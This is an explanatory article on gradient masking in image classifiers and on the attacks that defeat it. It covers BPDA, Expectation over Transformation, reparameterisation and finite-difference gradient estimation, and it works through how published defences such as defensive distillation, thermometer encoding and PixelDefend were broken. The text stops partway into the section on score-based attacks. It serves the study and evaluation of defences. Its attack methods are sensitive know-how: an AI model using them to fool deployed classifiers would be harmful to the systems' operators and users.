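# Gradient-approximation and random-walk attacks on gradient-masking defences

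## What does a gradient-masking defence hide?

Gradient masking occurs when the derivatives that an attacker would normally follow do not lead to inputs that fool a machine-learning model, although such inputs exist. A masked model can seem secure because standard attacks fail on it. Its designers report a high robustness score, and a somewhat different attack then finds the errors. Attackers do this by replacing the missing derivative with an approximation, estimating the derivative from the model's outputs, or searching at random without one.

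### From classifier to attack

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input x, here a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one number for each class. In a neural network, the raw numbers are called logits, and a final step called softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the model's label for the image.

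Training uses a measure of error called the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy is close to 0 when the model is confident and right, and it grows as the probability of the correct class falls. To train a network, an optimiser differentiates the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input. The resulting input gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The Jacobian is a larger table that holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input, so for ten classes and 784 pixels it has 10 rows and 784 columns.

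*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs that a model misclassifies with high confidence after small but deliberately worst-case changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets two conditions: the altered image x′ must be close to the original x by some distance measure, and the model must label x′ incorrectly. The perturbation budget, ε, limits that distance. Without a limit, an attacker could change the label by replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the largest change to any single pixel value, and under the ℓ2 norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A third measure, ℓ0, counts how many pixels differ. A common ℓ∞ budget for small colour images is 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

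Projected gradient descent, PGD, is the standard way to search within the budget. In the form that *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, implements, it begins at a random point near the image and then repeats one update:

x₀ = x + u, where u holds a random number between −ε and ε for each pixel

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

Here L is the loss, y the correct class, ∇ₓ L the input gradient at the current image, and α the step size. The sign function reduces each pixel's derivative to +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero derivative moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.031, a pixel that started at 0.500 can end anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε.

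PGD applies the sign function to the gradient, so a derivative of 10⁻³⁰ moves a pixel exactly as far as a derivative of 10. The attack fails when the computer stores a derivative as zero or when a derivative has the wrong sign, and masking defences cause both.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues observed that nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, which rely on the gradient. They concluded that a network trained to withstand PGD should also withstand a wide range of other attacks. The field largely adopted PGD as a test, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats it as the standard benchmark for defences. But when an evaluator uses PGD to judge somebody else's defence, the result means little unless the gradient carries information about where the model's errors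 lie. A masked model's gradient lacks that information, so the model passes the test because PGD can't find its errors.

Evaluators report the results of such tests as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This is only an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compares two ways to evaluate robustness. Proving a lower bound is sound but much harder in practice, while attacking the model gives an upper bound that is not very informative if the attacks are weak. The field therefore emphasises adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

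### What the attacker may see

PGD needs the input gradient, and computing it requires full access to the model, which is the white-box setting. For defences that use randomness, Athalye and colleagues specified that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the defence and the distribution of its random numbers, but not the values the defence will draw at test time.

Attackers of deployed systems can often only send the model an input, called a query, and read its answer. They can use a score-based attack if the answer includes class probabilities or logits, but they need a decision-based attack if it is only the final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorted attacks by the information they use and included a third type, the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and hopes that inputs that fool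 the substitute also fool the target. All three types are called black-box attacks.

Someone who holds a model's weights can still attack it without using them. Brendel and colleagues did this when they tested networks they had trained themselves and passed only the winning label to their attack. Label-only attacks are useful to evaluators as well as outsiders because a broken derivative cannot affect them.

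### Masked by training, masked by design

The simplest mask changes only the form of a classifier's output. In an article on adversarial example research, OpenAI described a classifier that can run in two modes. In one it outputs probabilities, say 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the image shifts those numbers slightly, and the gradient shows which changes favour "cat". In the other mode it outputs only the word "airplane". A tiny change to the image leaves that output the same, so the gradient is zero. The network is identical in both modes, so it makes the same mistakes.

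*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) illustrates how masking differs from real robustness. Each image sits inside a region where the model's label is right, and beyond the region's boundary the label is wrong. A robust model has a boundary farther from the image, whereas in a masked model the boundary can stay where it was while the gradient at the image points somewhere else.

Training can produce gradient masking unintentionally. Gomes tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 16/255. It classified 71% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy rose to 88.5% under the same single-step attack at the same budget, but fell to 0% under PGD with 25 steps. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for masked networks and found that it rose sharply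 close to the image, then fell rapidly. A single large step passes over this peak, while PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient each time, so it can still find adversarial examples. How much a model is masked therefore depends on the attack, and Gomes argued for treating masking as a matter of degree.

Athalye and colleagues used a separate term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, whether or not the designer intended it. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and distinguished three mechanisms that produce them.

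Shattered gradients are non-existent or incorrect, either because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable. A typical construction puts a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary trained classifier f, so that the protected model computes f(g(x)). The preprocessor is meant to remove the attacker's changes, for instance by removing noise, while changing the image only a little, so that g(x) ≈ x.

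Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Suppose a defence shifts each image by a small, random number of pixels before classifying it. The attacker's gradient is correct for the shift used on that pass, but the next pass uses a different one. An attack that relies on one sample therefore follows a direction that may work only for that shift.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole loop is the product of the derivatives of its passes. Over 50 passes, this product is about 10⁻¹⁵ if each pass halves the derivative and about 10¹⁵ if each pass doubles it. The attacker may therefore be unable to use the loop's derivative even though it is well defined.

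### A rounding step

A toy preprocessor shows how little a shattered gradient can mean. Let g round each pixel value down to the nearest tenth:

g(x) = floor(10x) / 10

At x = 0.43, g gives 0.4, as it does for every value from 0.40 up to just below 0.50. The function is therefore flat around 0.43, and its derivative there is zero. The chain rule multiplies the classifier's derivative by the derivative of g, so the product is also zero. PGD receives a gradient of zeros and does not move after its random start.

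Yet g still rises as x rises. When x increases from 0.43 to 0.53, the output goes from 0.4 to 0.5, and when x reaches 0.73, the output reaches 0.7. Over distances much longer than one step of the staircase, the output rises about as fast as the input. The derivative doesn't show this because it describes an infinitely small neighbourhood, and the output rises only in jumps at the edges of the steps.

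An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can already use those jumps. Raising the pixel from 0.43 to 0.461 leaves the output at 0.4, but lowering it to 0.399 takes the output from 0.4 to 0.3, so a change of 0.031 in the image becomes a change of 0.1 in what the classifier receives. The rounding therefore blocks some changes and magnifies others about threefold. Which effect matters more depends on the classifier behind the rounding and can't be determined from the zero derivative.

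### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case of masking had no rounding step in its design. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique that other researchers had invented for compressing networks. In ordinary distillation a large network labels the training data with its probabilities and a smaller network learns from these "soft" labels. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size, and it depends on a setting called the temperature, T, by which softmax divides every logit:

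softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer to equal, and lowering it concentrates them on one class. The first network trains at a high temperature, for example 100, and produces soft labels at that temperature. The second network trains on those labels at the same temperature, then runs at a temperature of 1 when it is in use.

Papernot and colleagues used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, altering at most 112 input values. They took 100 images each from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes. They reported that the attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 95.89% to 0.45% at a temperature of 100. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients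 available to an attacker shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, which the team took as evidence that the network had become smoother.

They also derived the Jacobian at temperature T. Every entry has a factor of 1/T, so for fixed logits a higher temperature means smaller derivatives. They supposed that the weights would preserve this low sensitivity once the temperature went back to 1, and said that the point needed further formal analysis. But training changes the logits. Cross-entropy pushes the network towards confident answers, and if softmax divides the logits by 100, the network can reach the same confidence by making them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a network's logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation, and to 482 with distillation at temperature 100.

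With two classes, for example, an image whose correct class leads by 2 after the division by 100 gets probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12 during training. At temperature 1, softmax uses the undivided lead of 200, and the wrong class gets a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as 0.

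With two classes, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the product of two factors:

∇ₓ L = p(wrong) · ∇ₓ (z(wrong) − z(correct))

The second factor still points towards the wrong class, but the first has rounded to zero, so their product is zero. Papernot and colleagues ran their experiments in 32-bit arithmetic, as is usual on graphics processors. In 64-bit arithmetic, which can represent numbers far smaller than 10⁻⁸⁷, the gradient in this example would be nonzero and have the correct signs, and PGD uses only the signs. Of the three mechanisms, this one best fits shattered gradients, because numerical rounding removes the derivative.

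In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by the distillation temperature T again before computing the gradient, and made two other minor changes to the original attack. At temperature 100, the modified attack made the network assign the wrong class they had chosen to 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, though they warned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

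The attacks in their longer paper used the logits instead of the probabilities. They minimised the gap between the highest rival logit and the logit of the target class, which does not saturate, and they succeeded on every image for distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Brendel and colleagues later wrote that attacks on the logits brought success back to almost 100%. These rates count any adversarial example, however large the change to the image, so the size of the change also matters. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. It therefore gave some protection, though Carlini and Wagner judged it marginal, and the CIFAR-10 changes remained small even after nearly doubling.

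Using logits was not enough to make an attack work. The original few-pixel attack already used them, but it failed on distilled networks because it gave equal weight to changes in every logit, including those of classes with no chance of being predicted, and distillation made this flaw worse. The fast gradient sign method still failed even when the logits were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

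Papernot and McDaniel themselves acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade defensive distillation, and in the same year Brendel and colleagues fooled distilled networks with an attack that used only their predicted labels. The defence is still a good example because we can state exactly what it hid. Dividing all the logits by 100 does not change which of them is largest, so the distilled network gives every possible image the same label at temperature 1, where its gradient vanishes, as at temperature 100, where the gradient is usable. The adversarial examples are therefore the same at both temperatures, and at the same distances, so an attacker who cannot use the gradient at temperature 1 only needs another way to find them.

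## How can an attacker approximate a derivative that the defence has broken?

The methods in this section are all white-box, meaning the attacker has the defended model's code and weights. The attacker finds the operation that spoils the input gradient, substitutes something usable, and then runs PGD or another gradient-based attack as usual. Athalye and colleagues borrowed a derivative from a similar function when the original was zero or wrong, and averaged the derivative when it varied at random. When a long loop made it vanish or explode, they searched over different variables that bypass the loop.

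### Running the defence forwards but not backwards

Software computes an input gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the layers in order. The backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies together the layers' derivatives, from the last layer to the first. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) keeps the layer whose derivative is broken on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces that derivative with the derivative of a smooth approximation of the layer.

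The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. It suits a preprocessor g that alters the image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x. The identity has a derivative of 1, so the preprocessor drops out of the product:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

At each step, the attacker runs the current image through the preprocessor, computes the ordinary classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the image as it was before preprocessing. Bengio and colleagues described the same trick in 2013 as a way to train networks with random units, under the name "straight-through estimator". In *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a software library of attacks, one line of code is enough to wrap a defence so that its backward pass becomes the identity.

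Suppose a model applies the rounding function from the previous section, g(x) = floor(10x)/10, followed by f(u) = u², whose derivative is 2u. At x = 0.43, the forward pass gives u = 0.4 and an output of 0.16. The true derivative is 2 × 0.4 × 0 = 0. BPDA replaces g's derivative of 0 with 1, which gives 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Without rounding, the derivative would be 0.86, so BPDA's value is about 7% too small but has the right sign, which is the only part of the gradient that PGD uses.

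The identity has the wrong derivative for the rounding function at every point, but an attack can still succeed with it because the classifier responds to many pixels at once, and the approximation is good for their sum. Raising this one pixel by the full budget of 0.031 still does not change its rounded value. But an image has thousands of pixel values, and if they are spread evenly across the scale, raising all of them by 0.031 moves 31% of them up to the next step, which raises each of those rounded values by 0.1. The average rise is 0.031, the same as under the identity.

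BPDA also works on a layer in the middle of a network, and the stand-in need not be the identity. Suppose that the loss is c(b(a(x))), where a is the part of the network before the broken layer b, and c is everything after it. The attacker chooses a smooth function s that approximates b and computes

∇ₓ c(b(a(x))) ≈ J_a(x)ᵀ · J_s(a(x))ᵀ · ∇c(b(a(x)))

where J is a Jacobian and ᵀ means that its rows and columns are swapped. The stand-in s supplies only the middle factor. The last factor still depends on the real output of b. As Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, pointed out, the result is the gradient of neither the real model nor the smooth one. Each step is therefore slightly off, and the attack often needs more of them than an attack with exact gradients would.

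An attacker could avoid this mixture by using the stand-in on both passes, but the result would be the exact gradient of a different model. If the stand-in is the identity, that model is the undefended classifier. In the toy example, the attacker would raise the pixel from 0.43 to 0.461 and see the output rise from 0.185 to 0.213, while the real model's output stayed at 0.16. With the real layer on the forward pass, each step starts from what the defence actually did to the previous one, so later steps can correct earlier errors. Athalye and colleagues tried using the stand-in on both passes against two of the defences described below, and found it completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

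BPDA can also make an attack worse. Dhillon and Carlini warned that it applies an incorrect gradient, and that in many cases attacks do worse with it than without it unless the attacker applies it very carefully. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), PGD with the true gradient always beat BPDA on two models whose image transforms imitate the retina and the visual cortex, which suggests that the true gradients were usable. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison covered only two images, a panda and a frog, and BPDA would also have lost if the identity function were a poor approximation of those transforms.

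The method is still in use. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes a BPDA attack on a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model before classifying them. The attack treats the whole diffusion model as the identity because computing exact gradients through it takes too much time and memory. An attacker with no plausible stand-in can use gradient-free methods, as Uesato and colleagues did in 2018.

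### Averaging over the defence's random choices

Against a randomised defence, whose gradient changes with every draw, Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, looks for an image that raises the loss on average over all the draws. If t is a random transformation from a distribution T, the attacker maximises the expected loss E[L(t(x), y)]. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k samples:

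∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x), y)

Suppose a pixel's derivative is +1 on 60% of draws and −1 on 40%. Brightening the pixel helps the attacker on average, but an attacker who relies on one draw gets the wrong sign 40% of the time. The average of 100 draws has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. The attacker draws new transformations at every step, so even with a small k, the search has used a varied sample of them by the end.

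Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed EOT for physical objects rather than for randomised defences. They wanted adversarial examples that still work when the camera angle, lighting or distance changes. Examples made for a single view usually fail under such changes. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes, and picked a wrong class at random for each. They then optimised each image over random rotations, rescalings, shifts, brightness changes and noise. When they tested each image under 1,000 new random transformations, the classifier chose the attacker's class 96.4% of the time on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern on its shell. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, and a turtle in 2.

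The wider the range of transformations an adversarial example must withstand, the larger the change to the image generally has to be, so a randomised defence can in principle force an attacker to use more of the perturbation budget. Experiments are needed to determine whether the attack would exceed that budget.

An attacker can easily combine EOT and BPDA. If a preprocessor is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker makes several random forward passes, uses a differentiable approximation of the preprocessor on each backward pass, and averages the gradients.

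### Searching only among images that the defence leaves alone

Some defences clean an image with a long loop, which may itself be an optimisation that searches for a similar but more natural picture. Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through the loop altogether. The attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop g does not change:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then searches over z instead of over pixels. Any candidate image has the form x′ = h(z), so the defended model computes f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), and the gradient needs only one pass through h:

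∇_z f(h(z)) = J_h(z)ᵀ · ∇f(h(z))

Reparameterisation does not work for every preprocessor. The toy rounding function leaves an image unchanged only if every pixel is an exact tenth. A smooth h can't move from one tenth to the next without passing through the values in between, so only a constant h satisfies the condition. Reparameterisation suits defences that pull images towards a continuous set, such as the outputs of a generative model, which is a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The condition must also hold for the defence as it actually runs, which mattered for Defense-GAN.

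### The ICLR 2018 case study

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these techniques on the nine ICLR 2018 defences from the previous section. They left out a paper that claimed only black-box security. They kept to each paper's perturbation budget and ran gradient descent until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. According to their conference talk, they first reproduced each paper's results against its original attacks, and they showed their own results to the papers' authors.

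Athalye and colleagues counted six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partially broken. The table gives the accuracies they reported, with one later correction.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Images | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
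| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0%, corrected to 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
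| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The rows do not form a ranking, because MNIST is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is much harder. The ℓ2 budgets are normalised for image size, so they are not comparable with the ℓ2 distances in the section on distillation. It is fair to call PixelDefend "completely broken" at 9%, because random guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would score 10%. Several of the papers recommended combining their defence with adversarial training (training the network on adversarial examples), but for these the table gives results for the defence alone.

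### Thermometer encoding and other shattered gradients

Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed a defence that changes how a network receives its input, in *Thermometer Encoding* (2018). Researchers had argued that adversarial examples exist because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so many tiny changes add up. Thermometer encoding breaks the linearity by replacing each pixel value x with a row of l zeros and ones:

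τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged and occasionally flips one digit, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Ordinary PGD could not run on such an input, so Buckman and colleagues built logit-space projected gradient ascent, an attack that works on the discrete codes. Against this attack, at a budget of 0.031, encoding alone gave 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to 80% when they also trained on examples generated by the attack.

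In their own tests, adversarial examples made on a different network, one with adversarial training but no encoding, cut the model's accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the special attack. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without access. The examples from the other network worked better, so the special attack must have been missing adversarial examples.

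For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit on the backward pass with a ramp:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding each τ̂(x)ₖ up to a whole number gives the original digit. (Their paper prints "floor", but only rounding up agrees with its definition of the encoding.) For a pixel at 0.66, the ramps are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then zeros, so the first six have a slope of 1 and the others a slope of 0. These slopes are a crude guide to how the digits change, because the seventh digit would flip if the pixel rose past 0.70, yet its ramp is flat at 0.66.

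The approximation was good enough for BPDA to cut the accuracy of the network without adversarial training to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at the full budget of 0.031. On the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% accuracy with the original attack, then cut it to 30% with BPDA. A network with the same kind of adversarial training but no thermometer encoding keeps about 50% at that budget, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Their explanation is that the model had trained against a weak attack and learned to withstand only that one. The masked gradient had weakened the attack used in both the training and the original evaluation.

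Guo, Rana and colleagues proposed five ways to transform an image before classification. BPDA with the identity defeated two of them, bit-depth reduction (the toy rounding function applied to real photographs) and JPEG compression. EOT alone defeated a third, random cropping and rescaling. The two strongest transformations were random as well as non-differentiable. One deletes random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and the other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues had measured over 60% accuracy for the best of these and attributed it to the attacker not knowing the random draws. An attack combining EOT and BPDA made the classifier choose the target class every time. Athalye and colleagues allowed that quilting might hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

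Local intrinsic dimensionality is a special case because Athalye and colleagues attacked it without approximating its gradient. Ma and colleagues had proposed this measure of how an input's neighbours are spread around it as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, and told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence. Ma and colleagues had tried to evade the detector by gradient descent and failed every time. The measure depends on the input's nearest neighbours, so a gradient computed for the current neighbours is a poor guide once the input has moved and its neighbours have changed. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and searched for examples that the plain classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of these as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

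### Random resizing, and a correction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of an ImageNet classifier. The defence resizes a 299 × 299 pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position inside a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Adversarial examples were surprisingly specific to one combination. Xie and colleagues optimised examples for images of one size, using a strong iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner, and then resized them by a single pixel. Inception-v3 classified 97.8% of the resized images correctly.

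Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the randomness. They optimised each adversarial example against a fixed set of 21 patterns and then tested it on random ones. The Carlini and Wagner attack left Inception-v3 with 0.6% accuracy on the 21 patterns but 62.9% on random ones. A single-step attack reduced accuracy on random patterns further, to 32.8%. They wrote that attacking all 12,528 patterns at once would be "computationally impossible" and might not converge. The defence, combined with adversarial training, came second of 107 entries in a public competition at the NIPS 2017 conference.

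The gap between 0.6% and 62.9% comes from overfitting to the 21 patterns. EOT avoids this by sampling new patterns at every step, so the attacker never has to process all 12,528 at once. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce Inception-v3's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, counting an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image on all ten random draws. The competition result had not shown that the defence could withstand such an attack, because the other teams had not designed their attacks for it. The 0% figure does not cover the strongest version in Xie and colleagues' paper, which added adversarial training and had kept 86.1% accuracy against the 21-pattern attack.

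Stochastic activation pruning puts the randomness inside the network. At each layer it keeps some neurons and sets the rest to zero, favouring neurons with large values. If a neuron's share of the layer's total absolute value is p, and the defence makes r random picks with replacement, the neuron survives with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ

Stochastic activation pruning divides the activations it keeps by q, their probability of being kept, to compensate for those it drops. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging ten gradients per step and reported that the model's accuracy fell to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

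That result came from an incorrect reconstruction of the defence. Dhillon, from the team that proposed the defence, and Carlini, from the team that attacked it, later found the error. The defence averages its output over many random passes, but the reconstruction used only one. To get normal accuracy on clean images from a single pass, Carlini had doubled r from the layer's width. In a layer of 100 neurons, this raises an average neuron's chance of survival from 63% to 87%, which removed much of the defence's protection. Once they corrected the error, the original attack failed, reaching its target class on fewer than half of the images even after more than 10,000 steps.

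Simple transfer worked better, as adversarial examples made on the same network without pruning reached the target class 70% of the time. The pruned network evidently behaved much like the original, and the randomness mainly hindered the optimiser. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used BPDA with random pruning on the forward pass and the unpruned network on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Averaging gradients over the randomness had not been enough on its own, and removing the randomness from the gradient worked better. They also noted that nobody would have found the mistake if the code for both papers had not been released.

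### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) observed that a generative model of natural images assigns low probability to adversarial ones. Their model, a PixelCNN, reads an image row by row and predicts a probability for each of the 256 brightness levels of the next value, given everything before it. PixelDefend goes through the image in the same order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed range, 16 levels either way for CIFAR-10. It then passes the purified image to an ordinary classifier. Against the strongest attack they tried, which changed each pixel by up to 8 levels, the method raised a standard network's accuracy from 0% to 46%. With adversarial training added, accuracy reached 70%.

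Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole pipeline. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each choice depends on the ones before it, so the unrolled computation is extremely deep. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned images identical to the originals. Generating 100 of them took about 10 hours on one graphics processor. They concluded that adversarial examples for the combined system were hard to find and invited others to try.

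To attack PixelDefend with BPDA, Athalye and colleagues ran the purifier forwards at every step and treated it as the identity on the backward pass, so they needed no gradient through it. The attacker still has to run one purification per step, but at the 3.6 images a second that Song and colleagues reported, 100 steps take under half a minute per image. The attack reduced accuracy to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also combined PixelDefend with the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, and found it no more robust than the adversarial training alone. They used PixelCNN++, a newer version of the generative model, because a trained copy was available, so the defence they attacked closely resembled the published one but was not identical to it.

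*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a different generative model for a similar purpose. A generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image of a handwritten digit. To classify an input x, the defence runs gradient descent from several random starts to search for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. Samangouei et al. attacked their own defence by differentiating through this search, with no limit on how much they could change x, and fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time. An attack with no such limit should always succeed, so the low rate mostly reflects a broken gradient.

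The generator itself supplies the function h that reparameterisation needs. Athalye and colleagues searched over z for an image close to x that the classifier gets wrong:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

Here ℓ is a term that falls when the classifier errs, and c sets its weight. The search succeeded on every image and took less than a minute for each. The changes needed were only about 1.46 times as large as those that fool an undefended classifier. Adversarial examples therefore exist among the generator's outputs, and a perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave them unchanged.

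In the actual Defense-GAN, the search for the nearest z stops at an approximate answer, so it changes even an image that came straight out of the generator. The condition g(h(z)) = h(z) therefore fails, and the change is often enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA, with the identity in place of the search, and reduced accuracy to 55%.

It is unclear how much of that 55% is real robustness. The figure is an upper bound from one attack that used a rough stand-in, and it depends on the inaccuracy of the search, which nobody designed as a protection. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues listed Defense-GAN on MNIST as an open challenge for other attackers. Samangouei and colleagues had not claimed that Defense-GAN works on CIFAR-10.

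### The two defences that held

Neither of the remaining defences hides anything from the attacker. Madry and colleagues choose the network's weights θ to minimise the loss on the worst image within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

During training, PGD finds an approximate worst case for each image, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to classify it correctly. Attacks on the finished model succeed on many images, which is one sign that the gradient stays useful. Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy on CIFAR-10 below what Madry and colleagues had claimed, which their table lists as 47%, so more than half of the test images remain open to attack. They also reported that the original evaluation had already included all of the checks for obfuscated gradients that they proposed. The method had proved difficult to apply to ImageNet,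 and training on ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection under other norms.

Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, generates strong adversarial examples on one network and uses them to train another, along with single-step examples, which take less computation. Its claim held because it was modest. Na and colleagues had tested their model with a strong iterative attack themselves and reported about 15% accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.015. The network of Madry and colleagues keeps over 70% accuracy under perturbations of the same size.

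## How can a gradient be estimated from a model's scores?

BPDA requires the defence's code and a plausible substitute for the operation that breaks the gradient. An attacker who has neither can still use a score-based attack, which sends the model pairs of slightly different images and compares the returned probabilities or logits. The attacker estimates the input gradient from the differences, then uses it in PGD or a similar attack.

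### Two queries for every pixel value

Let F(x) be the loss that the attacker computes from the scores for image x, and let eᵢ be an array with a 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. The central finite difference estimates the derivative for that pixel value from two queries:

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ [ F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

A Taylor expansion gives the error. Write F′, F″ and F‴ for the first three derivatives with respect to this one pixel value:

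F(x ± h·eᵢ) = F ± h·F′ + h²·F″/2 ± h³·F‴/6 + …

Subtracting the two versions cancels the terms in F and F″, and dividing by 2h leaves F′ + h²·F‴/6 plus smaller terms. On a smooth function, halving the step therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. A one-sided difference, [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x)]/h, needs about half as many queries because the same F(x) can be reused for every pixel value. However, halving the step only halves its error.

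A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at two queries per value, one full gradient takes 6,144 queries and ten steps of PGD take 61,440. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, has 268,203 values and requires 536,406 queries per gradient. At 10 milliseconds a query, that would take about an hour and a half.

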